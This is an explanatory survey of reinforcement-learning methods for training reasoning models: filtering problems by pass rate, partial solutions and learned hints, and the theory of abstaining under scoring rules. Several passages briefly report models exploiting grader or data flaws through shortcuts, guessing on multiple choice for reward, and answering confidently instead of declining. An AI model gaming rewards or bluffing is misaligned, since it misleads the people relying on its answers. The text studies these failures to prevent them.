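A trainer who removes problems until the model is ready for them needs a schedule for retrying them. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* describes a method by An and colleagues (2025) that divides training into stages. At the start of each stage, the current model attempts the whole training set again, and the trainer keeps the problems that are now challenging but solvable. A problem that was too hard in the first stage can therefore enter training in the second or third. Each stage requires a full round of rollouts, including on all the problems that are still too hard.

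Washbourne and colleagues combined several schedules for ZAYA1-8B. The first stage of reinforcement learning used 84,604 maths problems, puzzles and related tasks, all with a measured pass rate of at most 0.75 and most of them well below that. Between later stages, the team measured the pass rates again with the current model and removed the problems that had become easy. Throughout, dynamic sampling dropped a problem's group of attempts from an update if all of them failed. The published cut-off therefore excludes only easy problems, and a hard problem could be left out of many updates and still contribute later.

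The second stage used 400 programs that generate puzzles at an adjustable level of difficulty. Before training, the team searched for the level at which the model would solve half of each program's puzzles. They tried a level, counted successes, updated an estimated curve of pass rate against difficulty, and chose the next level from that curve. During training, the level followed a simple rule based on groups of 16 rollouts:

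- If more than 70% of the rollouts succeed (at least 12 of 16), raise the level by one.
- If none succeed, lower it by one.
- Otherwise leave it alone.

The trainer can replace a puzzle that is too hard with an easier one of the same kind, rather than dropping that kind altogether, and bring back the harder version once the model is ready. This only works for tasks that a program can generate at different levels of difficulty, which excludes most competition problems and bug reports.

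ZAYA1-8B's score on AIME 2026 rose from 68.3% to 89.1% over all of its reinforcement learning, but Washbourne and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from filtering. They say that when learning stalled, they could usually trace it to problems that were too easy or effectively impossible within the length limit, or to flaws in the data or grader that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

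An earlier model report, *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), also combines methods. The model's trainers first removed problems that were too easy or too hard, then filtered again during training, and found that the second filter still brought a substantial benefit. One proposal aims to reduce cheating by keeping training tasks well below the limit of a model's ability.

### What a filter throws away

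Xia and colleagues observe that the problems most useful for extending a model's ability are often the ones that give no signal. A trainer who removes them gets faster progress on problems the model can already partly solve, but may never teach it to solve the rest.

For all-fail groups, the reply is that GRPO learns nothing from them, so removing them loses only the chance of a rare success on a later attempt. A return schedule can recover some of that chance, and a hint might produce the success sooner. This reply does not cover filters that keep a narrower band of pass rates. A floor of 0.3 discards every group of 16 with one to four correct rollouts, even though GRPO could learn from those successes.

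Chakma and colleagues found some evidence that a model learns slowly from problems it rarely solves. They tracked maths problems that their small model solved occasionally, but no more than about 10% of the time. Average reward on these problems, which another team had called unlearnable, rose by 0.042 per 100 updates, compared with 0.112 for problems labelled learnable and 0.380 for easy ones. The rise was slower partly because fewer of the groups of answers sampled for the hard problems contained both right and wrong answers. But 22% of the hard problems produced at least as many of these mixed groups as the average learnable problem, and reward on them still rose slowly.

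This supports arguments both for and against removing hard problems. The model does learn something from them, so filtering them out loses that learning. But it also seems to learn less from each useful group on these problems, so it may be better to return to them when the pass rate is higher. Waiting helps only if training on other problems raises the pass rate in the meantime.

Sampling error makes the loss larger. At a pass rate of 0.1, all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. If that happens, a fixed filter drops the problem for good. Dynamic sampling skips it only for that pass, and the chance that it fails this way in five separate passes is about 1.5%, even if the model doesn't improve.

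Trainers can reduce the error by pooling all the attempts on a problem before making a decision. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of using 128 rollouts to find problems with a pass rate below 10%. They either counted all 128 together or split them into four blocks of 32 and listed a problem only if every block agreed. Requiring agreement made the list less stable. When they repeated each procedure, the two lists overlapped by 79% with the four blocks and 88% with the single count.

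These mistakes may not do much damage to the trained model. Chakma and colleagues tested two versions of a filter, one that removed 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed 28%. After five training runs with each, accuracy differed by less than one point. The experiment used a half-billion-parameter model and was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. Still, the result makes a large loss of accuracy from noisy filtering less likely, at least on average and on problems similar to the training set.

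### A pool in which every problem has an answer

The last objection is that training only on strictly filtered problems might teach the model to assume it can solve whatever users ask, which is often false. A strict filter keeps only problems that the model has recently solved at least once, so it removes unsolvable problems along with those the model can't solve yet. "I can't solve this" is then never the best response to a training problem.

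The closest experiment is by Peng and colleagues, who trained one version of a model only on solvable problems. Its accuracy on these problems rose from 15.9% to 39.6%, but the share of unsolvable problems it recognised fell from 34.6% to 4.1%. Their full method adds unsolvable problems to the training set and makes other changes. After 120 updates, the model trained this way solved 40.1% of solvable problems and recognised 46.3% of unsolvable ones. So the model could learn to recognise unsolvable problems without losing accuracy on solvable ones.

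*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different kind of training, in which a four-billion-parameter model learned to state its confidence by imitating examples. After a filter removed the low-confidence examples, nearly all of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, and the model learned to give the same confidence for every question. With 729 examples at 5% and 963 at 95%, it learned to separate questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

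Neither experiment tests filtering by pass rate. Peng and colleagues left out only problems with no answer, while a pass-rate filter also leaves out many answerable problems. The confidence study did not use reinforcement learning. A direct test would train two models with the same reward on the same collection of problems, one with the filter and one without, and compare how often each gives a wrong answer to a problem it can't solve. No such test appears to have been published.

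In that test, keeping the unsolved problems would probably make little difference under a binary reward, since all-fail groups have no effect. The objection is stronger when the trainer also rewards abstention, because the filter then removes the problems on which abstaining earns reward.

A filter designed for binary rewards can remove that credit. Dynamic sampling, as Yu and colleagues define it, keeps a group only if some of its answers are correct and some are not. It would discard a group of seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", even though a three-way reward gives the "I don't know" a different advantage from the wrong answers. To combine the two methods, a trainer should filter by the variance of the reward instead, as *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* does for rewards with more than two values.

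## Help the model until it succeeds

Trainers who give zero reward or filter out unsolved problems leave the model to find its first correct solution without help. The case for helping is that a model often fails repeatedly because it hasn't found the right sequence of steps, even though it may be able to carry out each one. Suppose a solution requires five correct decisions and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts on average. If the trainer supplies the first three decisions, the model succeeds once in 100 attempts. If the trainer supplies four, it succeeds once in ten, and 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures.

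### Searching harder without help

Qu and colleagues first tried to make a model explore more widely on its own. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, and tested three common changes to the algorithm.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more options. With the bonus, the model solved about as many problems as with ordinary training, but its entropy grew out of control early on and never recovered. Looser clipping raises the cap on how much one update can increase a token's probability, so a rare success has more effect. This also raised entropy, but the model did not solve more problems. Qu and colleagues suggest that one large step towards an unlikely solution takes probability away from the model's usual choices without properly teaching it the new one.

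The third change was to reward pass@k instead of individual correct answers. The model did worse as k increased, on both pass@k and pass@1. If the pass rate is zero, pass@k is zero too, so the new objective provides no training signal. To encourage variety, the objective also gives some of the credit for a success to the wrong attempts, which weakens an already rare signal.

### Starting from part of a solution

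Their own method, POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution. It works as follows:

1. Take a problem that the model never solves, and cut its human solution at several evenly spaced points.
2. Let the untrained model continue from each opening, and keep the shortest one from which it succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
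3. Put the opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it ends.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of prompts with and without the opening.

The model itself writes every token that the training rewards, so the rollouts are "on-policy" and the model never learns to imitate the human's text. In the same study, the model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 48% to 34% after it was trained to imitate full human solutions directly.

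The table gives POPE's results in per cent, all measured on prompts without an opening. HMMT 2025, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, is the harder of the two competitions.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard, with help | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
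| 256 hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard + 256 easy, with help | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| 256 hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard + 1,000 easy, with help | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%, so the model could learn to solve many of them without help. (A problem with no successes in 128 attempts can still have a pass rate of up to about 2.3%.) Help raised pass@1 by only two more points but pass@16 by almost ten, so the model solved a wider range of problems at least occasionally.

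Most of the gain on AIME came from the easy problems. When the training data included 1,000 of them, help added only 0.1 points. On HMMT, help added 3.4 points to pass@1 and 10.3 to pass@16, which fits the idea that practice on hard problems mainly improves results on hard tests.

In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) reimplemented POPE and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 MATH problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts. The model trained with POPE averaged 30.3% pass@1 on three benchmarks, compared with 27.8% for plain GRPO. On models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, POPE led by half a percentage point or less in single training runs, and two similar methods scored below plain GRPO.

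### Why the skill might carry over

At test time the model has to write the opening itself, and it isn't obvious that learning to finish solutions helps with that. Qu and colleagues suggest that once the model can finish from some intermediate point, it only has to get near that point to solve the problem. Reasoning models also tend to restate and recheck earlier steps, so they practise parts of the opening while continuing from it.

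They tested this by changing the instruction to forbid the model from repeating or paraphrasing the opening. The model then solved more problems with help and fewer without it. Discouraging the overlap between the two situations weakened the transfer, as the explanation predicts.

Agrawal and colleagues object that this kind of training optimises the probability of success with help, while the trainer wants success without it. To correct this, they weight each response by its probability without the help divided by its probability with the help, so a solution copied from the help gets almost no weight. If the model succeeds 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with help, successes get an average weight of 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 and failures get 0.99/0.50 = 1.98.

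Applying this correction exactly makes the average update the same as in training without help, which is close to zero when the unaided pass rate is close to zero. Help would then only replace a rare, large signal with a frequent, tiny one. Agrawal and colleagues instead weight each token separately, which is probably a much milder correction, since most tokens in a solution are about as likely with the help as without it.

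The corrected version scored higher than POPE on the benchmarks at all three model sizes, reaching 31.7% with the seven-billion-parameter model. But at three billion parameters, its pass@1 on the hard training problems was only 1.3%, compared with POPE's 6.1%. So the benchmark gains can't come only from learning to solve the hard problems.

### How much help to give

A longer opening makes success more likely but leaves less for the model to work out. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) turns this trade-off into a rule for choosing the length. The right length also changes as the model improves. POPE sets the length before training, so an opening that produced one success in eight at the start may later produce eight in eight, and a group in which every attempt succeeds has no effect on training.

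*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the openings during training. Every ten updates, the method compares the recent success rate with a target of 50%, then lengthens the openings if the rate is too low or shortens them if it is too high. Harder problems get slightly longer openings. Over the last fifth of training, a falling cap reduces the length to zero.

Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 difficult maths problems and tested it without help on 1,000 others of the same kind. All methods had the same training budget, not counting the calibration that sets the initial lengths.

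| Method | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30.1 |
| GRPO without the never-solved problems | 30.8 |
| Openings of fixed length | 36.2 |
| Openings adjusted during training | 48.2 |

The second row compares help directly with filtering, and help did much better. Part of the advantage is that the model has less to write when it starts partway through a solution, so it went through the data about twice in the time plain GRPO took to go through it once. But plain GRPO still did far worse when it ran for as many updates. The results come from one independent researcher who has not released the training code, so they need replication more than most.

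### Training a second model to write hints

A hint can leave more of the work to the model than the opening of a solution does. Xia and colleagues train two models together, a solver and a hinter. When all eight of the solver's attempts at a problem fail, the hinter reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, then writes four hints. The solver makes eight new attempts with each hint, and the eight made with the best-scoring hint replace the failed attempts in the update.

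A hint's score has two factors. The first is the probability that it produces a mixed group. The second falls as *hint reliance* rises, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the solver's correct answers are with the hint than without it. Xia and colleagues prove that reliance limits how much of the success can depend on the hint:

p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

Here p is the pass rate without the hint, p_h is the pass rate with it, and ρ is the average reliance of the correct rollouts. If p_h is 50% and ρ is 3, p is at least 2.5%. The guarantee weakens quickly for long solutions because reliance adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens gives ρ = 10 and a guaranteed pass rate of about 0.002%. Xia and colleagues divide reliance by length when they score hints. This is a sensible way to rank hints, but the resulting score no longer guarantees a minimum pass rate without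 the hint.

The penalty for reliance changed what the hinter wrote. For a geometry problem about the path of a moving intersection point, the hinter trained without the penalty wrote 108 words that set up the coordinates and equations. The hinter trained with the penalty wrote 18 words suggesting that the solver introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The solver succeeded 38% of the time with the long hint and 13% with the short one.

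The method also rejects hints that reveal the answer, but this check is imperfect. Another published hint describes a trapezoid's diagonal as "just above 25" long, and the correct length is exactly 25.

On six maths benchmarks, average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 41.1% with plain GRPO, 42.7% with learned hints and no reliance penalty, and 44.2% with the penalty. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 21.9%, 23.7% and 24.6%. Each update took 2.6 times as long as a plain GRPO update for the Qwen model and 3.8 times as long for the Llama model. All the methods had the same number of updates, not the same computing time.

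### Making the answer easier to find

A trainer who has the answer but no worked solution can change the format of the question. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) rewrite each hard problem in three easier forms: multiple choice with four options, multiple choice with ten, and a version that shows part of the answer. If the answer is 101, the last version might show the first digit and leave two blanks. The model must write out the full answer, not just the letter of an option.

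Each problem starts in the four-option form and moves up one level when at least half the attempts succeed, until it is back in its original form. Chen and colleagues started from problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. The table shows, in per cent, how often two models solved such problems in their original form after training, and the models' average scores on five other benchmarks.

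| Model and training | Hard problems | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 6.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Cog-DRIFT | 10.1 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Cog-DRIFT | 8.6 | 19.6 |

Training on the hard problems with plain GRPO made both models worse on other tests, while Cog-DRIFT improved them. But the Qwen model's largest gain, 12 points, was on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Without GPQA, its average rises only from 48.0% to 49.8%, so some of the improvement may come from practice with multiple-choice questions.

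Multiple choice also lets the model earn reward by guessing. If a model picks among four options at random, a group of eight attempts will include both right and wrong answers 90% of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. In an early test, Chen and colleagues trained on correct answers to one format at a time. Training on the four-option format carried over least well to the original problems (11.1% solved), while training on partly revealed answers carried over best (18.9%).

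### Grading each step against an expert's

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, take the help furthest, by removing the need to reach the final answer at all. Their method, SRL, splits an expert's solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, thinks in its own words, and then writes the next step. The reward is the similarity between that step and the expert's:

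reward = 2M / T

M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of the two steps, so identical steps earn 1 and steps with nothing in common earn 0. The thinking is not graded. Unlike the partial credit for verified progress, this reward measures resemblance, so a correct step that takes a different route scores poorly. But it distinguishes between attempts even when the model would never finish the problem.

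Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 difficult problems with solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. The average score on four maths benchmarks was 24.6% before training, 24.5% after GRPO, and 16.6% after imitation of the full reasoning. They report 27.6% for SRL and 28.3% for SRL followed by GRPO. However, the individual scores they list for SRL average 26.9%, which would put it barely ahead of the 26.6% for an older method that starts near the end of a solution and works backwards. Without a filter that dropped groups with nearly equal rewards, SRL averaged 24.7%, about the same as before training.

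The results for software repair were stronger. A seven-billion-parameter coding model, given the files that needed repair, fixed 5.8% of the bugs in a standard test before training and 14.8% after. The experts' steps in this task were commands, which can be written in fewer equivalent ways than a line of mathematics.

### Do easy problems help with hard ones?

Easy problems are the cheapest form of help, since they need no solutions or hints, but two careful experiments disagree about whether they work.

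Prakash and Buvanesh tried four algorithms on only the large star-shaped networks described earlier, with ten branches of ten nodes: a version of GRPO, two methods that give credit for individual steps, and one that rewards the best of several attempts. All four had a success rate that stayed at zero. The step-level methods estimate a step's value by checking whether attempts that continue from it succeed more often, so they also need some successes. When the researchers supplied successful attempts from a more capable model, the trained model's output often collapsed into repetition.

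They then kept the GRPO variant and changed only the training data.

| Networks mixed with the large ones | Result on large networks |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Learned |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | Not learned; the model often explored only two branches |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | Not learned; the model looked up connections and never backtracked |
| All three kinds | Learned |

The two failures show that an easy problem can teach a shortcut that works only on easy problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) similarly found that training a model on an easy problem mainly strengthened internal features associated with short chains of reasoning that resolve immediately. Prakash and Buvanesh advise trainers to include problems of every difficulty they have, because it is hard to know in advance which problems will teach the right skill.

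Qu and colleagues found the opposite for mathematics. They mixed their 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Progress on the hard problems was fast at first but levelled off below the result of training on the hard problems alone. Mixing in 1,000 easy problems reduced pass@1 further, to 2.2%.

They attribute this to *ray interference*, which *Ray Interference* (2019) identified as a cause of stalled learning in reinforcement learning generally. It arises when different tasks pull the same parameters in different directions and the model, because it learns from its own attempts, gets more useful data on the tasks it already does well. Those tasks then dominate the updates, and progress on the others stalls. The 2019 paper stresses that such plateaus don't occur everywhere.

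In a smaller test, Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem and one easy one. When the easy problem was worded very differently from the hard one, the model learned the hard one much more slowly. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of similar wording. The main text describes a slight speed-up, but a figure caption describes slower learning than with the hard problem alone.

The two studies probably got different results because their easy problems differed in how much they had in common with the hard ones. One procedure, following each branch to its end and then backtracking, solves star networks of any size. A model trained only on the five-by-five networks solved about 65% of the large ones. Qu and colleagues chose their easy maths problems by pass rate, and nothing ensured that these used the same ideas as the hard ones.

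A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates this factor. Its easy problems contain none of the decisions that make the hard ones hard. GRPO reached 99.1% on the easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on the hard ones. With guidance, the model reached 99.5% on the hard problems after accepting an average of 7.4 guided solutions per run. So few were enough because the same few decisions kept coming up.

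The two studies also started from different success rates on hard problems. The network model had no successes on large networks, so easy problems could hardly slow its learning there. The maths model occasionally solved its hard problems, and adding easy ones left fewer updates for them. With 1,000 easy problems in the mix, the hard ones made up only a fifth of the training set. The model still ended up better at hard problems than it had been at the start, so the easy problems slowed learning without preventing it. A trainer could check which case applies by training briefly on the easy problems alone and measuring whether the pass rate on the hard ones rises.

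### What help requires and what it leaves out

Most of these methods need a worked solution, and SRL needs one that splits cleanly into steps, but Cog-DRIFT needs only the answer. The model that provides the help doesn't have to be stronger than the one being trained. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) used openings written by smaller models, and these also produced more mixed groups. But they lowered the average reward, so some of those groups may have come from problems the model would otherwise have solved every time. For a problem that nobody has solved, a trainer has no reference solution and no answer to check against.

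Help also makes errors in the answer key more dangerous. If the key is wrong and every attempt fails, the model learns nothing under GRPO, so the error does no harm. But if a hint leads the model to the wrong answer in the key, GRPO rewards it. Chen and colleagues kept only 958 of the 8,922 problems that their model never solved, choosing those where GPT-5.4's answer matched the key. This also removed problems that were too hard for GPT-5.4. Their Llama model scored 32.2% on a maths benchmark after training on the 958 problems and 24.2% after training on the full set, though the Qwen model's score barely changed.

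The model may also come to depend on the help. In Xia and colleagues' training, reliance on hints rose steadily when there was no penalty, and the loss of transfer under POPE's modified instruction also suggests dependence. Hints also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks altogether. Qu and colleagues expect that problems requiring such knowledge will need training on the solutions themselves, even though this did damage in their own experiments.

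Many problems stay unsolved even with help. After POPE training on the hard set alone, the model still could not solve 57% of those problems in 16 attempts, and in Agrawal and colleagues' reimplementation it could not solve 87%. None of these methods rewards the model for responding differently to problems it still cannot solve. A wrong answer and "I don't know" earn the same reward for correctness, and POPE instructs the model to give a final answer every time.

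## When declining to answer is the right choice

Even after training with filters and hints, a model will face questions that it is likely to get wrong. "I don't know" may be a better response than a guess, depending on how likely an error is and how serious it would be. *Selective prediction* is the theory of predictors that may decline to answer. It dates to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied character-reading machines that could reject an unclear character instead of guessing.

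### Chow's rule

In Chow's approach, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) calls the cost-based model, errors and rejections each carry a penalty, and the best policy is the one with the lowest expected penalty. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives that policy, which is to reject a case when the best guess is too unlikely to be right.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any three-way reward. Suppose that the model's answer has probability p of being correct. Answering earns p × r_right + (1 − p) × r_wrong on average, and declining earns r_abstain for certain. So the model should answer only if

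p > (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong)

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and both abstaining and a wrong answer earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". The training method TruthRL gives wrong answers a reward of −1 instead, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 1/2.

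Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work in the other direction. They choose a threshold t and make a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". Putting these values into the formula gives back the chosen threshold:

[t/(1 − t)] / [1 + t/(1 − t)] = t

A threshold of 0.5 therefore needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the middle value, which is a slip.)

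A trainer can get the same threshold by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from each of the rewards (1, 0.75, 0) and multiplying by 4 gives (1, 0, −3). GRPO's normalisation removes shifts and changes of scale, so both sets of rewards produce the same advantages.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the way the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 60% to 61% makes a machine reject another 2% of all cases. Its answer to each of these had about a 40% chance of being wrong, so errors fall by about 0.8% of all cases. An operator could work this out without knowing the right answers, but only if the machine's probabilities are correct.

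### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines both as averages over all the questions that might come up, so a test set gives only an estimate of each.

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a *risk–coverage curve*. The table shows one for ten questions, starting with the model's most confident answer and adding the others in order of decreasing confidence. The last three columns give the total score under different penalties for a wrong answer, with 1 point for each correct answer and 0 for each question declined.

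| Coverage | Confidence in the answer added | Result | Selective risk | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | Right | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.92 | Right | 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 0.88 | Right | 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.80 | Right | 0% | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| 50% | 0.70 | Wrong | 20% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.65 | Right | 17% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
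| 70% | 0.60 | Right | 14% | 6 | **5** | 3 |
| 80% | 0.45 | Wrong | 25% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.35 | Wrong | 33% | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 100% | 0.20 | Right | 30% | **7** | 4 | −2 |

The thresholds for the three penalties are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the model should answer ten, seven and four questions respectively. Those choices also give the highest scores in this example, though with so few questions, luck could easily have produced a different result. For a penalty of 9, the threshold is 0.9 and the model should answer only the first two questions, for a score of 2. Answering four would have scored 4 this time, but on average the third answer loses 0.2 points and the fourth loses 1.

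The threshold applies to each question separately, so it isn't a target for the error rate. A model with a threshold of 0.5 may give some answers that are barely more than 50% likely to be right, but most of its answers will be more likely to be right than that. The seven answers in the example have an average confidence of 79%, which implies a selective risk of about 21%, well below 50%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much a predictor could answer if it had to guarantee that it would never make an error. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only when all these rules agree. If the list of possible rules is finite and one of them is perfect, the share of cases declined has a guaranteed limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many possible rules, there may be no such guarantee. Even when the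 rules only separate two classes with a straight line, some distributions of cases force any predictor that must never err to decline everything.

### Stating the threshold in the question

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for usually does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry may be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues propose ending each test question with an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a stated threshold t, along with the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Some exams for people already state scoring rules like these, including India's engineering entrance exam and the American Mathematics Competitions.

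Stating the threshold means graders don't have to agree on one correct penalty. It also lets a single model be the best at every threshold, whereas with unstated thresholds a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a bold model under another. Kalai and colleagues also want these instructions added to the main benchmarks, because separate tests for false answers have less influence on developers. They call a model *behaviourally calibrated* if, for every stated threshold, it answers exactly the questions on which its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. An evaluator can check this by comparing correct and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

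Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they all scored below zero on the penalty scale, so each would have done better by declining every question.

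The models scored higher when each answered twice and declined if it judged that its two answers disagreed. At a threshold of 0.5, this consistency check raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that they did not use when they answered only once.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. In an ordinary conversation, even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly still has to judge how much an error would matter.

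### Guaranteeing an error rate

It can be hard to put a cost on an error at all. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding when an autopilot should hand control back to the driver. Their method asks for a maximum error rate instead. It starts with a trained image classifier and works as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's confidence on a set of labelled images that it did not train on.
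2. Try a threshold, and count the errors among the images above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is compatible with that count.
4. If this rate is above the target, raise the threshold. If it is below, lower the threshold to answer more.
5. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

The third step uses the same calculation as the upper limit on a pass rate after a run of failures, but counts errors instead of successes. Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted 99.9% confidence for the whole search, which tries 13 thresholds when there are 5,000 images. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% under those conditions, the classifier would need 943 answers with no mistakes, or more answers if it made any.

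On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier mislabeled about 6.5% of images when it answered every time. When it could decline, it answered 79% of them with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%. On ImageNet, which is harder and has a thousand categories, another classifier answered 59% of images with a guaranteed error rate of at most 2%, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses. When only the first guess counted, it answered 26% under the same guarantee.

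The guarantee applies to one target chosen in advance (*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, 2026). Someone who tries several targets and keeps the most attractive result would need to correct for having several chances to be wrong.

### Why the order of confidence matters

A model can be calibrated and still gain nothing from abstaining. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time. Its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it answers every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. To lower its selective risk while still answering some questions, a model needs higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

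Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how much ranking by confidence matters by comparing two measures of confidence for the same ImageNet classifier. One was the highest score the classifier gave to any label. The other was how little that score varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When the classifier answered only for the 60% of images with the highest confidence, its first guess was wrong 10% of the time with the first measure and more than 20% of the time with the second.

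The wording of a language model's answer can be a very weak signal of whether the answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with the main subject removed. They recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. But only about 17% of answers contained a hedge, so discarding all the hedged answers would lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

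A model's decision to decline can be more informative than its wording. Kalai and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions when they gave no scoring rule, getting 16% of all the questions right and 21% wrong. When they told it to guess if unsure, it answered nearly everything and got 22% right and 77% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the original ones. The model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, even though many of its original answers were also wrong.

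Calibration still matters when someone sets the threshold in advance. A model that ranks its answers perfectly but always states between 95% and 99% confidence would answer every question at a threshold of 75%. With labelled examples, a trainer could correct this by finding the stated confidence at which the model is right 75% of the time. The best correction may also differ between kinds of question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Training can also improve the probabilities directly, for example by rewarding a low Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome.

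### Learning what to decline

The simplest way to decide when to decline is to set a threshold on the predictor's confidence. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, instead train two functions together, one that predicts and one that decides whether to decline. The two functions can come from different families, and the confidence threshold is a special case of this approach.

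A separate rejector helps when a predictor makes confident mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern. For example, a language model might be confidently wrong about events after its training data was collected. A threshold on its confidence would let those answers through, but a separate rejector could learn to decline questions about recent dates.

*SelectiveNet* (2019) combined the predictor and the rejector in a single neural network. A language model that can write either an answer or "I don't know" also does both jobs with one network, so reinforcement learning with a three-way reward trains the two together. The model can then raise its average reward by answering better or by declining more often.

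### Stopping partway through a solution

A pass rate is an average over many attempts, and partway through an attempt the chance of success may be much higher or lower. Suppose a problem has a 50% pass rate, but by the halfway point half the attempts have a 90% chance of succeeding and the rest have a 10% chance. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.3, and a wrong answer earns 0, a model that must decide before it starts should attempt the problem, for an average reward of 0.5. If the model can abstain halfway through, it should do so on the attempts with a 10% chance, which raises the average to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

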